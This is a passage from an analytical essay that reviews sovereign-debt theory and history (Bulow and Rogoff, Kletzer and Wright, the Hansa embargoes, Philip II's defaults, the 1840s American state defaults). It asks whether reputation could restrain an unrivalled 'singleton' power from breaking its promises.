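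Bulow and Rogoff say less about lenders who think the country might be honest by nature. A selfish government could imitate an honest one for a while, but it would repudiate its debt once that debt reached its highest point relative to the country's income. They conjecture that if lenders saw only a small chance that the country was honest, it could borrow at most a very small amount.

### A power with no foreign bank

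The defaulter in the theorem puts money in a foreign bank and expects to get it back, because a court in the bank's own country would make the bank pay. The sovereign therefore benefits from courts that cannot bind it. Its deposits must also be safe from its old creditors, which is less certain in practice. The creditors can go to the same courts and try to seize the deposits, and Bulow and Rogoff think this is the real reason defaulters have trouble using financial markets. Hatchondo and Martinez, in *Sovereign debt and default risk*, note that sovereign immunity limits the creditors' right to do so. Immunity thus protects a sovereign's savings as well as making its debts hard to collect, which adds to the temptation to default.

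A singleton has no foreign bank to hold its savings. Everyone who could hold them lives under its rule, and after a breach those same people may no longer want to deal with it. To that extent, the critique is weaker for a singleton than for a small country.

Two papers by Kehoe and Chari show why it matters whether the people holding a government's savings can refuse to repay them. In both, the government deals with its own citizens, and the outcome is compared with the best plan the government could follow if it could bind itself in advance. In *Sustainable Plans and Debt*, Kehoe and Chari (1989) let only the government default. They find that the trigger threats they study cannot support the best plan if it involves positive government debt. In *Sustainable Plans and Mutual Default* (1989), they let the citizens default as well. It is then possible for the government never to default, provided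 that people discount the future little enough and government spending fluctuates enough. A plausible reason for the difference is that a government cannot simply default and live on its savings if its citizens can refuse to pay it back.

A singleton's subjects could hardly refuse to repay what it lent them, since it controls taxation and nobody can resist it. In this respect it resembles the government in the first of these papers. But its power to collect is useful only if its subjects have something to repay with. A small country can save by lending abroad, because people there want to spend now and repay later. A power that rules the whole economy has no outside borrowers, so if it wants more next year than next year's work will produce, it has to store goods this year or build something that will produce them.

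Storing goods may be enough to replace the loan. Suppose our country has no bank and can only put grain in a granary. It stores the 4.44 it owes and needs 4 in the next bad year to match the loan, so it can lose 10 per cent of the grain to rats and damp. The next table shows how much the country could borrow if its granary lost more than that, with a discount factor of 0.60.

| Share of the grain lost in a year | Credit ceiling |
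|---|---|
| 45 per cent or more | 4.0 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8 |
| 20 per cent | 3.3 |
| 11 per cent | 2.4 |
| Less than 10 per cent | 0 |

A granary that loses nearly half of its contents is no use to a country this impatient, so the ceiling on lending is the same as in Eaton and Gersovitz's model. As the granary improves, default becomes less painful, so lenders can safely lend less. Once the losses fall below 10 per cent, the granary is better for the country than a loan of any size, and the ceiling drops to zero.

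The same reasoning applies to a power that can make things for itself. If the power, using only what it keeps or gains by breaking its word, could provide for itself at every later date at least as well as others would have provided for it had it kept its word, then a reputation for keeping that promise does not restrain it, however patient it is. If it could not, it stands to lose the shortfall, and the calculations of the earlier sections apply to that shortfall. Bloise and colleagues reach a similar condition for debt in a market economy, where reputation can support lending if providing for oneself costs more than borrowing.

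This changes the earlier calculation for the leavers, which compared the 100 the enforcer could seize with trade worth 6 a year and assumed that the enforcer could not invest what it seized. Suppose it can invest the 100 and earn 7 a year without anyone's cooperation. It loses 6 a year, gains 7 and still owns the 100, so it seizes the property even if it does not discount the future at all. If it could earn only 2 a year on its own, seizing the property would leave it 4 a year worse off, and a patient enforcer would again have a reason to keep its word.

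So the patience that seemed to make a singleton more trustworthy than a Stuart king helps only if the singleton could not earn much on what it takes after everyone else had stopped dealing with it. A seized factory may yield 7 a year while its engineers are willing to work there and its suppliers deliver, but very little once they stop.

The 7 also has to take the form of things that replace the lost trade. Bulow and Rogoff assume that what a country can buy depends only on how much money it has. They reject models in which a country can get foreign machinery only with new loans and not with its own savings. That assumption is natural for a small country in a large world market, where there is always another seller. A singleton that everyone had stopped trusting would have no other seller. It could live on stored grain for years, but it could not store medical discoveries that had not yet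 been made. Unless it could make them itself, it would still depend on the people who could.

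## Under what conditions does reputation support lending after all?

Bulow and Rogoff's proof assumes that a defaulter can put its money in a bank that has to return it, that the interest rate is above the defaulter's own growth rate, and that everyone outside the loan market keeps dealing with it as before. Economists have since dropped each of these assumptions, and each time found that reputation can support some lending. But an enforcer without rivals is in a different position from a small debtor country, so an argument that reputation restrains the country may give little reason to think it restrains the enforcer.

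### When the bank can cheat too

Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, model lending when no court can bind anyone. A country with an unpredictable income deals with lenders whose income is steady. Nobody can store goods or take them from anyone else by force. Each party pays only if it expects to gain from what follows. The lenders pay the country in its bad years, and the country pays them in its good ones.

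Under these rules a defaulter's deposit is not safe. Suppose our country keeps the 4.44 it owes and deposits it with a new bank. In the next bad year, the bank will pay out only if it expects enough profitable business with the country later. Bulow and Rogoff avoid this problem by letting foreign investors make binding promises. As Kletzer and Wright point out, when only the investors can bind themselves, the country has to pay first, so it can buy insurance but cannot borrow. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, likewise find that reputation's power to support debt depends critically on whether bankers can also default.

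Lenders also need a threat they would actually carry out, and permanent exclusion may not be one. Kletzer and Wright therefore look for renegotiation-proof punishments, meaning that when the time comes to punish, the parties cannot find another self-enforcing arrangement they would all prefer.

The punishment they propose is a short moratorium. Lenders pay the defaulter nothing until it makes a payment big enough to give them the whole gain from resuming the relationship. Lending then resumes.

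Suppose our country has a discount factor of 0.70 and normally borrows 4 in bad years and repays 4.44 in good ones. It defaults in a good year and gets no loan in the next bad year. In the good year after that, it would pay up to 5.62 to regain access to loans, because paying 5.62 would leave it exactly as well off as never borrowing again. If lenders insist on 5.62, the default leaves the country as badly off as permanent exclusion would, even though it has missed only one loan.

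The lenders also have no reason to relent early, because even if they lent 4 in the bad year, the country would refuse to pay more than 5.62 in the good year. The same rule protects the country, since a lender who fails to pay in a bad year gets nothing more until he has made a payment that gives the country all the gain from starting again.

A new lender might still step in during the moratorium. Suppose a second bank lends the country 4 in the bad year and expects 4.44 back in the good one. When the 4.44 falls due, the original lender offers to resume lending for a payment of only 4. The country accepts and pays the second bank nothing. The second bank foresees this, so it never makes the loan. Kletzer and Wright describe such punishments as "cheat the cheater". They prove that no group consisting of the country and some of the lenders can do better by leaving the arrangement for another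 that its members would honor.

This requires other lenders to know whose customer the country is. The parties to a sovereign loan contract often fail to follow its written terms, and Kletzer and Wright suggest that its main use may be to give public notice that the relationship exists.

The history of sovereign lending fits this picture fairly well. Defaults seldom ended a relationship abruptly, and the two sides usually agreed on rescheduling, part payment or new loans. Kletzer and Wright cite a sample of American foreign loans from the 1920s, nearly half of which, by value, fell into default. The loans to national governments still earned 4.6 per cent a year, compared with 4.1 per cent on United States treasury bonds. However, Bulow and Rogoff's model of bargaining over sanctions also predicts constant renegotiation, so these facts do not show which threat brought the debtors back. Stronger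 evidence for Kletzer and Wright's view is that lenders and their governments have been markedly reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade.

The patience required depends on how much the country needs the lenders. Kletzer and Wright calculate it for a country whose output has a standard deviation of 4 per cent of its average, the typical figure for Latin America in the 1980s. They measure dislike of uneven consumption by a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 4, lending can smooth consumption partly if the discount factor is above 0.92 and completely if it is at least 0.96. With a coefficient of 3, the two figures are 0.955 and 0.978. A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a discount factor of about 0.95, could borrow if the coefficient were 4 but not if it were 3. The 15-and-5 country needs much less patience only because its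 income varies so much.

Kletzer and Wright's argument depends on a rule against taking things by force, which a singleton could break. Its subjects could hardly refuse to return its deposits, so it is in the situation Bulow and Rogoff describe, where everyone except the sovereign has to keep their promises. The argument therefore applies only to things the singleton cannot get by force, such as willing work or an invention that somebody could keep secret.

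Where the argument does apply, a moratorium is better than the endless boycott assumed in the example of the leavers, because the leavers recover their loss and trade can resume. Trade worth 6 a year has a present value of 114 to an enforcer with a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose its partners stop trading when it seizes the leavers' property, worth 100, and offer to resume a year after it pays compensation. If it pays one year after the seizure, compensation of slightly more than 99 is enough to make the seizure unprofitable, and the enforcer would be willing to pay up to 114. The value of the property falls within that range, so the partners could demand its return.

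The partners would still have to act together. "Cheat the cheater" deters a trader who delivers now and expects payment later, but not one who insists on cash before delivery. If the enforcer could buy all it needed for cash, the moratorium would do it very little harm.

### When one breach spoils other dealings

Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, trace Bulow and Rogoff's result to two conditions: the government has only one relationship that depends on trust, and it can earn the market return on savings abroad whatever it has done in the past. They examine what happens when the government can still save on these terms but has other relationships to protect.

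A reputation is partial if conduct in one relationship affects trust only in that relationship, and general if it affects trust elsewhere too. The debtor in Bulow and Rogoff's first theorem has a partial reputation, since only lenders change how they treat it.

The other relationships have to bring enduring benefits, which Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, distinguish from transient ones. A country that can save gets only transient benefits from its bankers, because once a repayment falls due, it can do better with a deposit than with another loan. An enduring benefit always lies partly in the future. For example, foreign engineers might be willing to work in the country as long as they trust the government to honour their contracts, and they could be as useful in the fiftieth year as in the first.

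If a default would make the engineers stay away, the country would lose what they add to its income each year, and savings would not help unless it could hire equally good people for cash. If the loss were 0.44 a year, the loan of 4 would be safe, just as it would be if creditors could impose a sanction of that size. Bulow and Rogoff had conceded this. But somebody has to impose a sanction, and may lose by doing so, whereas the engineers stay away to protect themselves.

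Linking relationships has a drawback. Suppose that, in the example of the leavers, the enforcer also gains 3 a year from inventors who show it their work before it pays them, and could gain 20 once by cheating them all. If reputations are partial, it needs a discount factor of 0.943 to leave the leavers' property alone and 0.870 to deal honestly with the inventors. If its reputation is general, it would lose 9 a year instead of 6 by seizing the property. But since it would lose the inventors' trust anyway, it would cheat them at the same time and gain 120 instead of 100. It then needs a discount factor of 120/129, or about 0.930, which makes the leavers' property easier to protect but honest dealing with the inventors harder to sustain.

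The inventors make the leavers safer but take on some risk from them. With a discount factor of 0.90, an enforcer with partial reputations would seize the leavers' property and go on paying the inventors, while one with a general reputation would seize the property and cheat the inventors too. If the inventors insisted on payment in advance, the enforcer could not cheat them, and the discount factor needed to protect everyone would fall to about 0.917. The most useful partners therefore have a lot to offer and have left little for the enforcer to take.

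Engineers may care about a default on bonds because they expect a borrower that defaults to break its labour contracts too. This expectation could be self-fulfilling, as permanent distrust of the enforcer can be. But the belief that debts and labour contracts are separate matters can also be self-fulfilling, so we cannot tell from this reasoning alone which belief people will hold.

People may instead take the default as evidence of the government's character. Kletzer and Wright note that an early version of Cole and Kehoe's work supposed that some governments might value honesty for its own sake. In that case, everyone can learn something about a government from its default, whether or not they ever lent it money. How much they learn depends on what they think caused the default. If it followed a failed harvest, it may be weak evidence about whether the government will honour its labour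 contracts.

A singleton deals with everybody in its domain about almost everything, so a general reputation could cover many kinds of dealings. But that breadth does not help if the singleton can command or make whatever its partners now give it freely.

### When the debtor could roll over its debt for ever

Hellwig and Lorenzoni reconsider Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter, which can save but never borrow again, and ask what determines the interest rate. Bulow and Rogoff take the world market rate as given, but that rate may change if every borrower in the market is free to default.

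In one example, two countries have incomes that alternate between 15 and 5, and one has its good year when the other has its bad one. Both have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.60, and neither is growing. If both could commit to repaying, each would consume a constant amount and the interest rate would be 67 per cent. If neither can, there is an equilibrium with an interest rate of zero. Country A borrows 2.5 from country B in each of its bad years and repays 2.5 in the next good year, so both countries consume 12.5 in good years and 7.5 in bad ones.

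If A refuses to repay, it can save the 2.5 and withdraw it in the next bad year. The deposit earns no interest, so A still consumes 12.5 in good years and 7.5 in bad ones and gains nothing by defaulting.

The interest rate falls to zero because A would default at any higher rate. Lenders would therefore refuse to lend to A, and B would have goods to save in its good years but no borrower it could trust. This pushes the rate down until A is willing to repay. If both economies grew at 2 per cent a year, the rate would settle at 2 per cent and the debts would grow as fast as incomes.

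The general condition is that a borrower at its debt limit must be able to pay off everything it owes by borrowing up to next year's limit. If D is this year's limit, D′ is next year's and r is the interest rate, then

D = D′/(1 + r)

When the future is uncertain, the right-hand side becomes the market value today of next year's limits across every situation that could arise. Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove that debt limits satisfy this condition if and only if they make a borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting.

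This is because any plan open to a country that starts at its debt limit and repays can be turned into one open to a defaulter. Adding each year's limit to that year's balance gives a plan that starts from zero and never goes below it, so a defaulter can follow it. The new plan pays for the same consumption because the limit grows at the rate of interest. The argument also works in reverse, so repaying and defaulting offer the country the same choices. If the limit grew more slowly than the rate of interest, the country would eventually have to make real repayments, and it would default. If the limit grew faster, the country would strictly prefer to repay, and lenders could safely lend it more.

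Country A only has to be able to roll over its debt. It does not need to do so, since it repays in every good year. If the interest rate were above the growth rate, as Bulow and Rogoff assume, a debt limit that grew at the interest rate would eventually exceed the value of all A's future income.

The two countries could reach the same result without loans, using a fixed stock of paper money worth 2.5. Each country would sell 2.5 of goods for the money in its good years and spend the money in its bad ones. The money is a bubble, meaning an asset worth more than it will ever pay its owner, because people expect to pass it on. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show more generally that self-enforcing private debt can support exactly the same patterns of consumption as government debt that has no taxes behind it and that the government repays only by issuing more.

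Debt of this kind depends heavily on what people expect. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody lends. When there is lending, the two countries' debt limits must add up to 2.5, but their circumstances don't determine how that total is divided between them.

A singleton could use this mechanism to issue a currency, and wanting to keep issuing it would give the singleton some reason not to repudiate it. The promise to the leavers is different, because issuing another promise cannot make up for the 100 that the enforcer leaves alone.

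### How robust is the low-interest case?

In practice, defaulters usually lose some output as well as access to credit. Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis (2014), in *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates*, show that if every defaulter loses a fixed share of its income for ever, however small, the equilibrium interest rate must be above the growth rate, the bubble disappears, and each country's debt limit equals the present value of the income it would lose. This is Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem, with the high interest rate derived rather than assumed.

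The amount of debt hardly changes, though. The table applies the result to the two countries, assuming that they have equal debt limits.

| Share of income lost after default | Interest rate | Debt limit of each country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 1.27 |
| 1 per cent | 7.4 per cent | 1.47 |
| 5 per cent | 32 per cent | 2.19 |

A penalty that averages 0.01 a year supports a debt of 1.27, because at an interest rate of 0.8 per cent a small permanent loss has a large present value. Bulow and Rogoff would attribute all of this debt to the penalty. Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis disagree. They ask how much a country would repay just to avoid the loss of income if it could still borrow after a default. That amount approaches zero as the loss does, so when the loss is small, nearly all the debt must depend on the fear of losing credit. This seems right to the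 extent that the country would not repay 1.27 just to avoid losing 0.01 a year if it could still borrow.

Bidian (2016), in *Robust bubbles with mild penalties for default*, finds that bubbles in unsecured private debt can also occur when the penalty for default is a temporary or permanent ban on trade. In that model, the bubbles lower interest rates and reduce welfare by discouraging saving.

A more serious difficulty is that the bubble that supports lending between Hellwig and Lorenzoni's countries probably could not arise in an economy where people can trade farmland or shares in factories. *Bubble Economics* (2023) sets out a result of Santos and Woodford that rules out bubbles if some asset always pays its owners at least a fixed share of the economy's total income. A bubble can exist only if the present value of all future income is infinite, but then an asset that paid, say, 5 per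 cent of that income would have an infinite price, which is impossible. An economy with farmland or factories probably has such an asset, while Hellwig and Lorenzoni's countries have only goods that they cannot store.

Reputation may also support lending when countries cannot insure against every risk, the case studied in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks* (Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, 2017). The market then puts a range of values, rather than a single value, on a country's future income. Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion still holds if the top of the range is finite (and, for technical reasons, if the value of income in the very distant future shrinks to nothing). Otherwise, a country that defaults may find it too expensive to reproduce by saving the insurance it used to get by borrowing, and that prospect can be enough to make it repay.

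In their later article, Bloise and colleagues give an example in which the interest rate moves above and below the growth rate. Suppose a country earns 10 every year and has a discount factor of 0.9. The interest rate is either 5.3 per cent or minus 6.5 per cent, with equal probability. The country keeps a constant debt of 1. In a year with the high rate, it can raise only 0.95 by promising to pay 1 next year, so it must pay the remaining 0.05 from its income. In a year with the low rate, it raises 1.07 and has 0.07 left to spend after repaying its debt.

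The country would save 0.05 by defaulting when the debt falls due. But if it repays, it can expect to gain an average of 0.01 in every later year, which is worth about 0.09 at its discount factor, so it repays. It could not roll over the debt for ever, because a long run of years at 5.3 per cent would make the debt explode. Saving is a poor substitute for credit here, because bank deposits shrink when the interest rate is minus 6.5 per cent. Bloise and colleagues point out that safe interest rates in developed countries have moved above and below growth rates. The amount a country can borrow in this example depends on its circumstances, whereas in Hellwig and Lorenzoni's model it depends on what lenders expect.

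Low interest rates can make such debt less secure in another way. *Sovereign debt crises and low interest rates* (Bloise and Vailakis, 2024) uses the model of Eaton and Gersovitz, in which a government sometimes defaults. When interest rates exceed growth in the long run, a government that reduces its debt is better able to pay the rest, so lenders have no reason to become more worried, and there is only one equilibrium. When rates move above and below the growth rate, a government with less debt also gains less from years when borrowing is cheap. Lenders may then see a cut in debt as a sign of trouble, demand higher rates and cause the default they feared. Severe penalties for default rule this out, but if small defaults bring only small penalties, a solvent government can default because lenders have lost confidence in it.

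### What each argument requires

| Argument | What has to be true | Could it be true of a ruler without rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Kletzer and Wright | Other parties can withhold what the ruler wants, and no court can force them to deliver | Only for things it cannot take by force |
| Kehoe and Cole | A breach costs the ruler trust in a relationship with lasting benefits that it cannot replace | Yes, if it still needs something that others provide freely |
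| Hellwig and Lorenzoni | Dealings never end, and interest rates are no higher than growth | Perhaps for its currency, but not for its promise to leavers |
| Bloise and colleagues | Saving protects the ruler less well than borrowing does | Unlikely, since it can pool risks across its whole domain |

Hellwig and Lorenzoni's argument requires an endless horizon, because nobody would lend in the last year to a debtor that could repay only with another loan. The other arguments require at least the prospect of further dealings. A moratorium is no threat to a ruler that will not want to trade again, and the engineers' future work is worth nothing to a ruler that will soon be able to do without them.

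## Have creditors and merchants disciplined rulers they could not sue?

In 1283 King Edward I of England admitted that many foreign merchants avoided his kingdom because their property was not safe there. About forty years earlier, English traders in the town of Boston had beaten Flemish merchants in a quarrel over a loan and taken their silver cups. A ruler strong enough to prevent such attacks was also strong enough to rob the merchants himself. Merchants could seldom use force against him, because late medieval castles were much easier to defend than to capture. No court could make him pay, but the merchants could stop coming to his kingdom.

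Greif, Milgrom and Weingast asked in 1994 when the threat of losing trade is enough to stop a ruler from cheating merchants, and Greif restates their answer in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. While trade is small, a merchant can protect himself by refusing to return if the ruler cheats him. Once trade has grown, merchants are safe only if some organisation can keep all of them away at once. Greif calls any such organisation a merchant guild, whether it was a society of traders, the government of an Italian city or the Hansa, a league of German towns.

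### Why a city can afford to rob one merchant

In the model, a city taxes a share τ of the trade passing through it and spends a share c on protecting merchants, so it keeps τ − c. In any year it can leave some merchants unprotected and save what it would have spent on them. Greif treats confiscation as another form of the same temptation.

More merchants bring more trade until it reaches the efficient level, where total trade is as large as it can be. At that level, another merchant would only take business from the others, and the city would lose very little trade if one merchant left.

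Suppose that x merchants bring a city trade worth x(2,000 − x)/10 a year. The efficient number is then 1,000 merchants, whose trade is worth 100,000. The city collects 10 per cent in tax and spends half of that on protection, so it keeps 5,000. If it leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 5 that year. He never comes back, but the other 999 take over nearly all his business. Total trade falls by 0.1, which costs the city 0.005 a year. The city would therefore cheat him unless it discounted the future at 0.1 per cent a year or less.

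It helps only a little if a cheated merchant warns his friends. If he and two others stay away, the city loses 0.045 a year, and it still cheats unless its discount rate is below 0.9 per cent. In the model itself, each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the market, so the city loses nothing and cheats however patient it is. This remains true if each victim warns ten friends or a hundred, as long as the number who stay away is proportional to the number cheated.

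A guild changes the calculation by telling everyone. If all 1,000 merchants stay away for good, the city loses its whole 5,000 a year. The guild does not even need to be very observant. Greif assumes only that its chance of discovering the abuse is at least as large as the share of merchants abused. For one merchant that is one in a thousand, so the city's expected loss is 5 a year, a thousand times what it would lose from his departure alone. With d for the discount factor, the city is honest if

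c ≤ (τ − c)d/(1 − d)

The left side is what the city saves by cheating, per unit of trade, and the right side is the present value of the income it puts at risk. The condition simplifies to d ≥ c/τ, so in the example the city needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the merchants bargained the tax down to 6 per cent, it would need at least 0.83, because cheating would put less income at risk.

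A small community that leaves the enforcer's order is in much the same position as the single merchant. The enforcer would hardly miss its trade, so the community needs others to respond on its behalf. But the others may have less reason to respond after the seizure than before it. Greif notes that when a ruler drives some merchants away, those who remain become more valuable to him, so he can more credibly promise to treat them well.

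### Keeping a boycott together

A city under embargo will try to tempt merchants back. When few merchants are trading, each is worth a lot to the city, so it can credibly promise to protect them. Greif finds the strictest version of the model implausible. In that version, everyone expects the embargo to continue whatever the city does, so the city has no reason to tempt merchants back and cheats anyone who turns up.

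Suppose the city in the example has a discount factor of 0.9. Up to 941 merchants could then trust it to protect them, even if each dealt with it separately and threatened only to withdraw his own business. Trade with 941 merchants would still be worth about 99,650, so an embargo that this many merchants broke would cost the city only about 17 a year out of 5,000. A less patient city would find it harder to reassure embargo breakers. So patience, which makes a ruler more trustworthy when merchants all act together, also makes it easier for him to prevent them from doing so.

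Guilds therefore used force and money to keep their members in line. When the German towns stopped exporting food to Norway in 1284, after Norwegians had pillaged a German ship, they stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. The embargo caused a famine, and the Norwegians made amends. Many guilds also controlled trade in their home towns, so a member who broke an embargo could lose valuable privileges. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) disputes that all of this was necessary. In its version of the model, a guild must be able to restrict its membership but does not have to punish its members.

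The history of Bruges supports the view that merchants' organisation mattered. In 1280 most foreign merchants left the city over its repeated abuses and moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but ignored its promises to the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges had authority only over merchants in the city, so it could not stop others in Germany from sending goods during an embargo.

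Over the following decades the German towns learned to coordinate. They expelled Bremen from their trading posts when its merchants refused to join the embargo on Norway, and in 1307 they imposed an embargo on Bruges by themselves. It lasted two years, and Bruges then kept its agreements for about half a century. During another embargo, in 1358, the Hansa threatened to permanently exclude any town that broke it. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne turned them down, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

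Other rulers were harder to discipline. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa imposed an embargo. The embargo hurt enough that four years later he promised to compensate the merchants and treat them well, but he did not keep his promise. The merchants returned in large numbers and were robbed again. Many died, and their losses came to 200,000 lire. A later ruler invited the Italians back, but could not offer guarantees that they would accept.

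Rulers could gain from a guild's power over them. Greif notes that they let foreign merchants organise even when the merchants could not have forced them to, and attributes this to the trade that a believable promise to protect them would bring. In 1161 Genoa secured a treaty protecting its merchants in North Africa. The treaty reduced customs duties only slightly, but Genoese trade there rose from at most 500 lire a year to more than 1,000.

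A singleton could likewise encourage its trading partners to form a guild. But the medieval guilds were based outside the territory of the rulers they disciplined. Bruges could not dissolve the Hansa's assembly, and the merchants could move to Aardenburg. A guild inside a singleton's domain would exist only as long as the singleton allowed it, so the singleton's promise not to seize property would depend on its promise not to break up the guild.

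### A king who stopped paying four times

Philip II, King of Spain from 1556 to 1598, urgently needed credit. Castile, the centre of his empire, was at peace for a total of six months during his reign. Silver from the Americas brought in 40 per cent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. He borrowed from bankers, mostly Genoese, who could not force him to repay, and he suspended payments to them four times.

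Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, examined 438 loan contracts that Philip signed between 1566 and 1600. He had already defaulted twice, soon after he took the throne. In September 1575 he stopped payment on 12.3 million ducats, nearly two years' revenue. The Genoese formed a consortium representing about 70 per cent of this debt, and nobody lent to him until a general settlement in 1577. The bankers recovered an average of 62 per cent of what he owed them, and they gave him a new loan. He defaulted again in 1596, on 5.4 million ducats. The parties settled within about a year, and the bankers lost an average of 20 per cent.

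The king tried to divide his lenders. In 1576 his officials offered two leading bankers, Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo, better terms on old debts if they would lend again. In 1596 Ambrosio Spinola negotiated for the group while also privately discussing a deal for himself. None of these talks produced a loan.

Drelichman and Voth think the structure of the loans helped hold the group together. Of the 63 families that lent to Philip, 27 belonged to a network connected by joint loans and provided 72 per cent of the money. Bankers also held one another's collateral and collected one another's debts. For example, when two of them lent the king 80,000 ducats in 1569, half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese bankers. If the two later made a separate peace with the king, the six could have kept the money.

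The Fugger family of Augsburg did not belong to this network, and Philip kept paying them during the default of 1575. They moved money for him but refused to lend him any. In September 1576 Hans Fugger warned his brother that the Spaniards would suck them dry and would include them in the payment stop if they ever disobeyed. His warning is direct evidence of the fear behind Kletzer and Wright's "cheat the cheater" strategies, though it comes from only one family. Drelichman and Voth acknowledge that they do not know exactly what the Genoese were thinking.

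The defaulter in Bulow and Rogoff's model saves instead of borrowing. Philip II could not easily have done the same, because he could not rely on bankers to return his deposits. Before 1575, a Genoese banker accepted 300,000 ducats from him in Milan and failed to return them. The dispute ended only when another banker offered the king a loan of the same size.

A direct sanction does not seem to have forced Philip to settle with his creditors. The Genoese stopped transferring money to his army in Flanders, which mutinied in 1576 and sacked Antwerp. James Conklin, an earlier historian of the debt, concluded that this disaster had forced the king to settle. But Drelichman and Voth find that other bankers and the Crown moved an average of 1.25 million ducats a year to Flanders during the default, compared with 1.1 million a year in the four years before. They blame the mutiny's consequences on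 the death of the governor, which left nobody with the authority to deal with the mutineers.

This makes the loss of credit a more likely explanation, but Philip may have settled partly because he could now afford to. His revenue from sales taxes rose from 1.1 million ducats in 1575 to 3.2 million in 1576, and his income from silver also jumped. Drelichman and Voth regard his defaults as excusable in Grossman and Van Huyck's sense, because each followed several years of poor revenue.

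Bankers lent to Philip II again after he defaulted in 1575. Bankers who had recently lent to him provided 91 per cent of his loans in the seven years before the default and 89 per cent in the seven years after. The interest rates stated in the contracts averaged 9.9 per cent. In a companion study, *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits*, Drelichman and Voth (2011) calculate that lending to him was profitable even on the worst assumptions, because good years more than made up for the losses.

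This level of discipline would not protect the leavers. An enforcer that seized property worth 100 and returned 62 two years later would still profit. The bankers could accept such terms because they had charged for the risk and expected to profit from future loans, but a community that leaves with everything it owns has no later loans on which to recover its losses.

Philip's weakness also came largely from his wars. He had to pay soldiers in distant places at short notice, and only a few bankers, based in a republic he did not rule, could lend him enough. A singleton has no wars to fight, and it can tax anyone who might lend to it.

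### American states that could ignore their creditors

By 1841 American states owed $198 million, most of it borrowed to build canals and railways or to set up banks. In 1841 and 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, treats these defaults as a test of whether reputation can make governments pay, because foreign creditors had almost no other way to enforce payment. The Eleventh Amendment prevented them from suing a state in the federal courts, and no one could blockade a state such as Indiana or stop its trade without confronting the whole United States.

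Creditors got little help from their own governments. Before Mississippi repudiated its debts, the Rothschild bank drafted a protest and asked the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, to have it presented in Washington. He refused, saying that Britons who buy foreign securities "do so at their own risk and must abide the consequences". *The American States' Debt Crisis of the 1840s* (Lemieux 2012) reproduces his reply from the historian Reginald McGrane.

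English finds that most states nevertheless repaid in full eventually, apparently because they wanted to keep borrowing. But Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, find that five of the nine governments repudiated at least part of their debts.

| Government | Debt per head in 1841, in dollars | Repudiated some or all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 74 | Yes |
| Louisiana | 68 | Yes |
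| Maryland | 32 | No |
| Illinois | 28 | No |
| Arkansas | 27 | Yes |
| Michigan | 26 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | 19 | No |
| Mississippi | 19 | Yes |
| Indiana | 19 | No |

The four states that did not repudiate owed about 63 per cent of the nine governments' total debt, so creditors did better than the number of repudiations suggests. However, *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, notes that three of the defaulters substantially renegotiated their debts.

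Whether a state paid its debt seems to have depended more on what the money had been for than on how much it owed. Mississippi owed as much per head as Pennsylvania, but Mississippi repudiated while Pennsylvania paid. Wallis and colleagues find that every repudiation was connected with borrowing to invest in banks. Mississippi had issued bonds to a bank on the understanding that the bank would service them, and never meant to use tax revenue. According to the Atlanta Fed, taxpayers in the southern states that repudiated had never expected to pay, and the banks had benefited only the large cotton growers. Repudiating states also tended to believe that somebody had defrauded them, which gave them the respectable excuse Machiavelli expected.

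Maryland and Pennsylvania put off introducing a property tax, but resumed payment once they had one. Creditors received everything they were owed, with back interest, three to five years late. Wallis and colleagues therefore emphasise the states' ability to raise revenue, while English emphasises their wish to borrow again. The two explanations are compatible, since a property tax explains how Pennsylvania could pay its foreign creditors, but not why it chose to impose an unpopular tax for their benefit when they could not have forced it to.

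*Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* observes that many of the states that refused to pay could borrow again fairly soon and on rather favourable terms. Louisiana, which had repudiated part of its debt, borrowed to build railways in the 1850s. Such cases make reputation a weaker explanation.

Constitutional limits on borrowing, rather than the states' records, may have reassured lenders. Between 1842 and 1852, eleven states adopted constitutions that required the government to raise taxes whenever it issued bonds and to get voters' approval. In North and Weingast's terms, these states had set a bad precedent and offered constraints instead. A singleton could adopt similar rules, but they would restrain it only while its own courts and voters could enforce them.

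The crisis also damaged the credit of every American state, including those that had not defaulted, and of the federal government, which had not defaulted either. This gave the states that were still paying a reason to want the others to pay. A singleton has no neighbours whose credit its default could damage, so it would not face this pressure.

### What default has cost since

The political scientist Michael Tomz makes one of the strongest modern cases for reputation. According to Drelichman and Voth's summary of his work, he finds that direct sanctions are rare. Countries that kept paying their debts in the 1930s mainly worried about being able to borrow later and did not expect trade retaliation or invasion. The handbooks investors used at the time also focused on each borrower's repayment record.

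Other studies suggest that sanctions may play a larger role. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier find that armed intervention by the United States in Latin America influenced the bond markets. Andrew Rose, in a study covering about fifty years, finds that trade between debtors and their creditors' countries fell during debt renegotiations. This fall need not be a punishment, though, because exporters may stop offering credit to customers in a country that has just defaulted.

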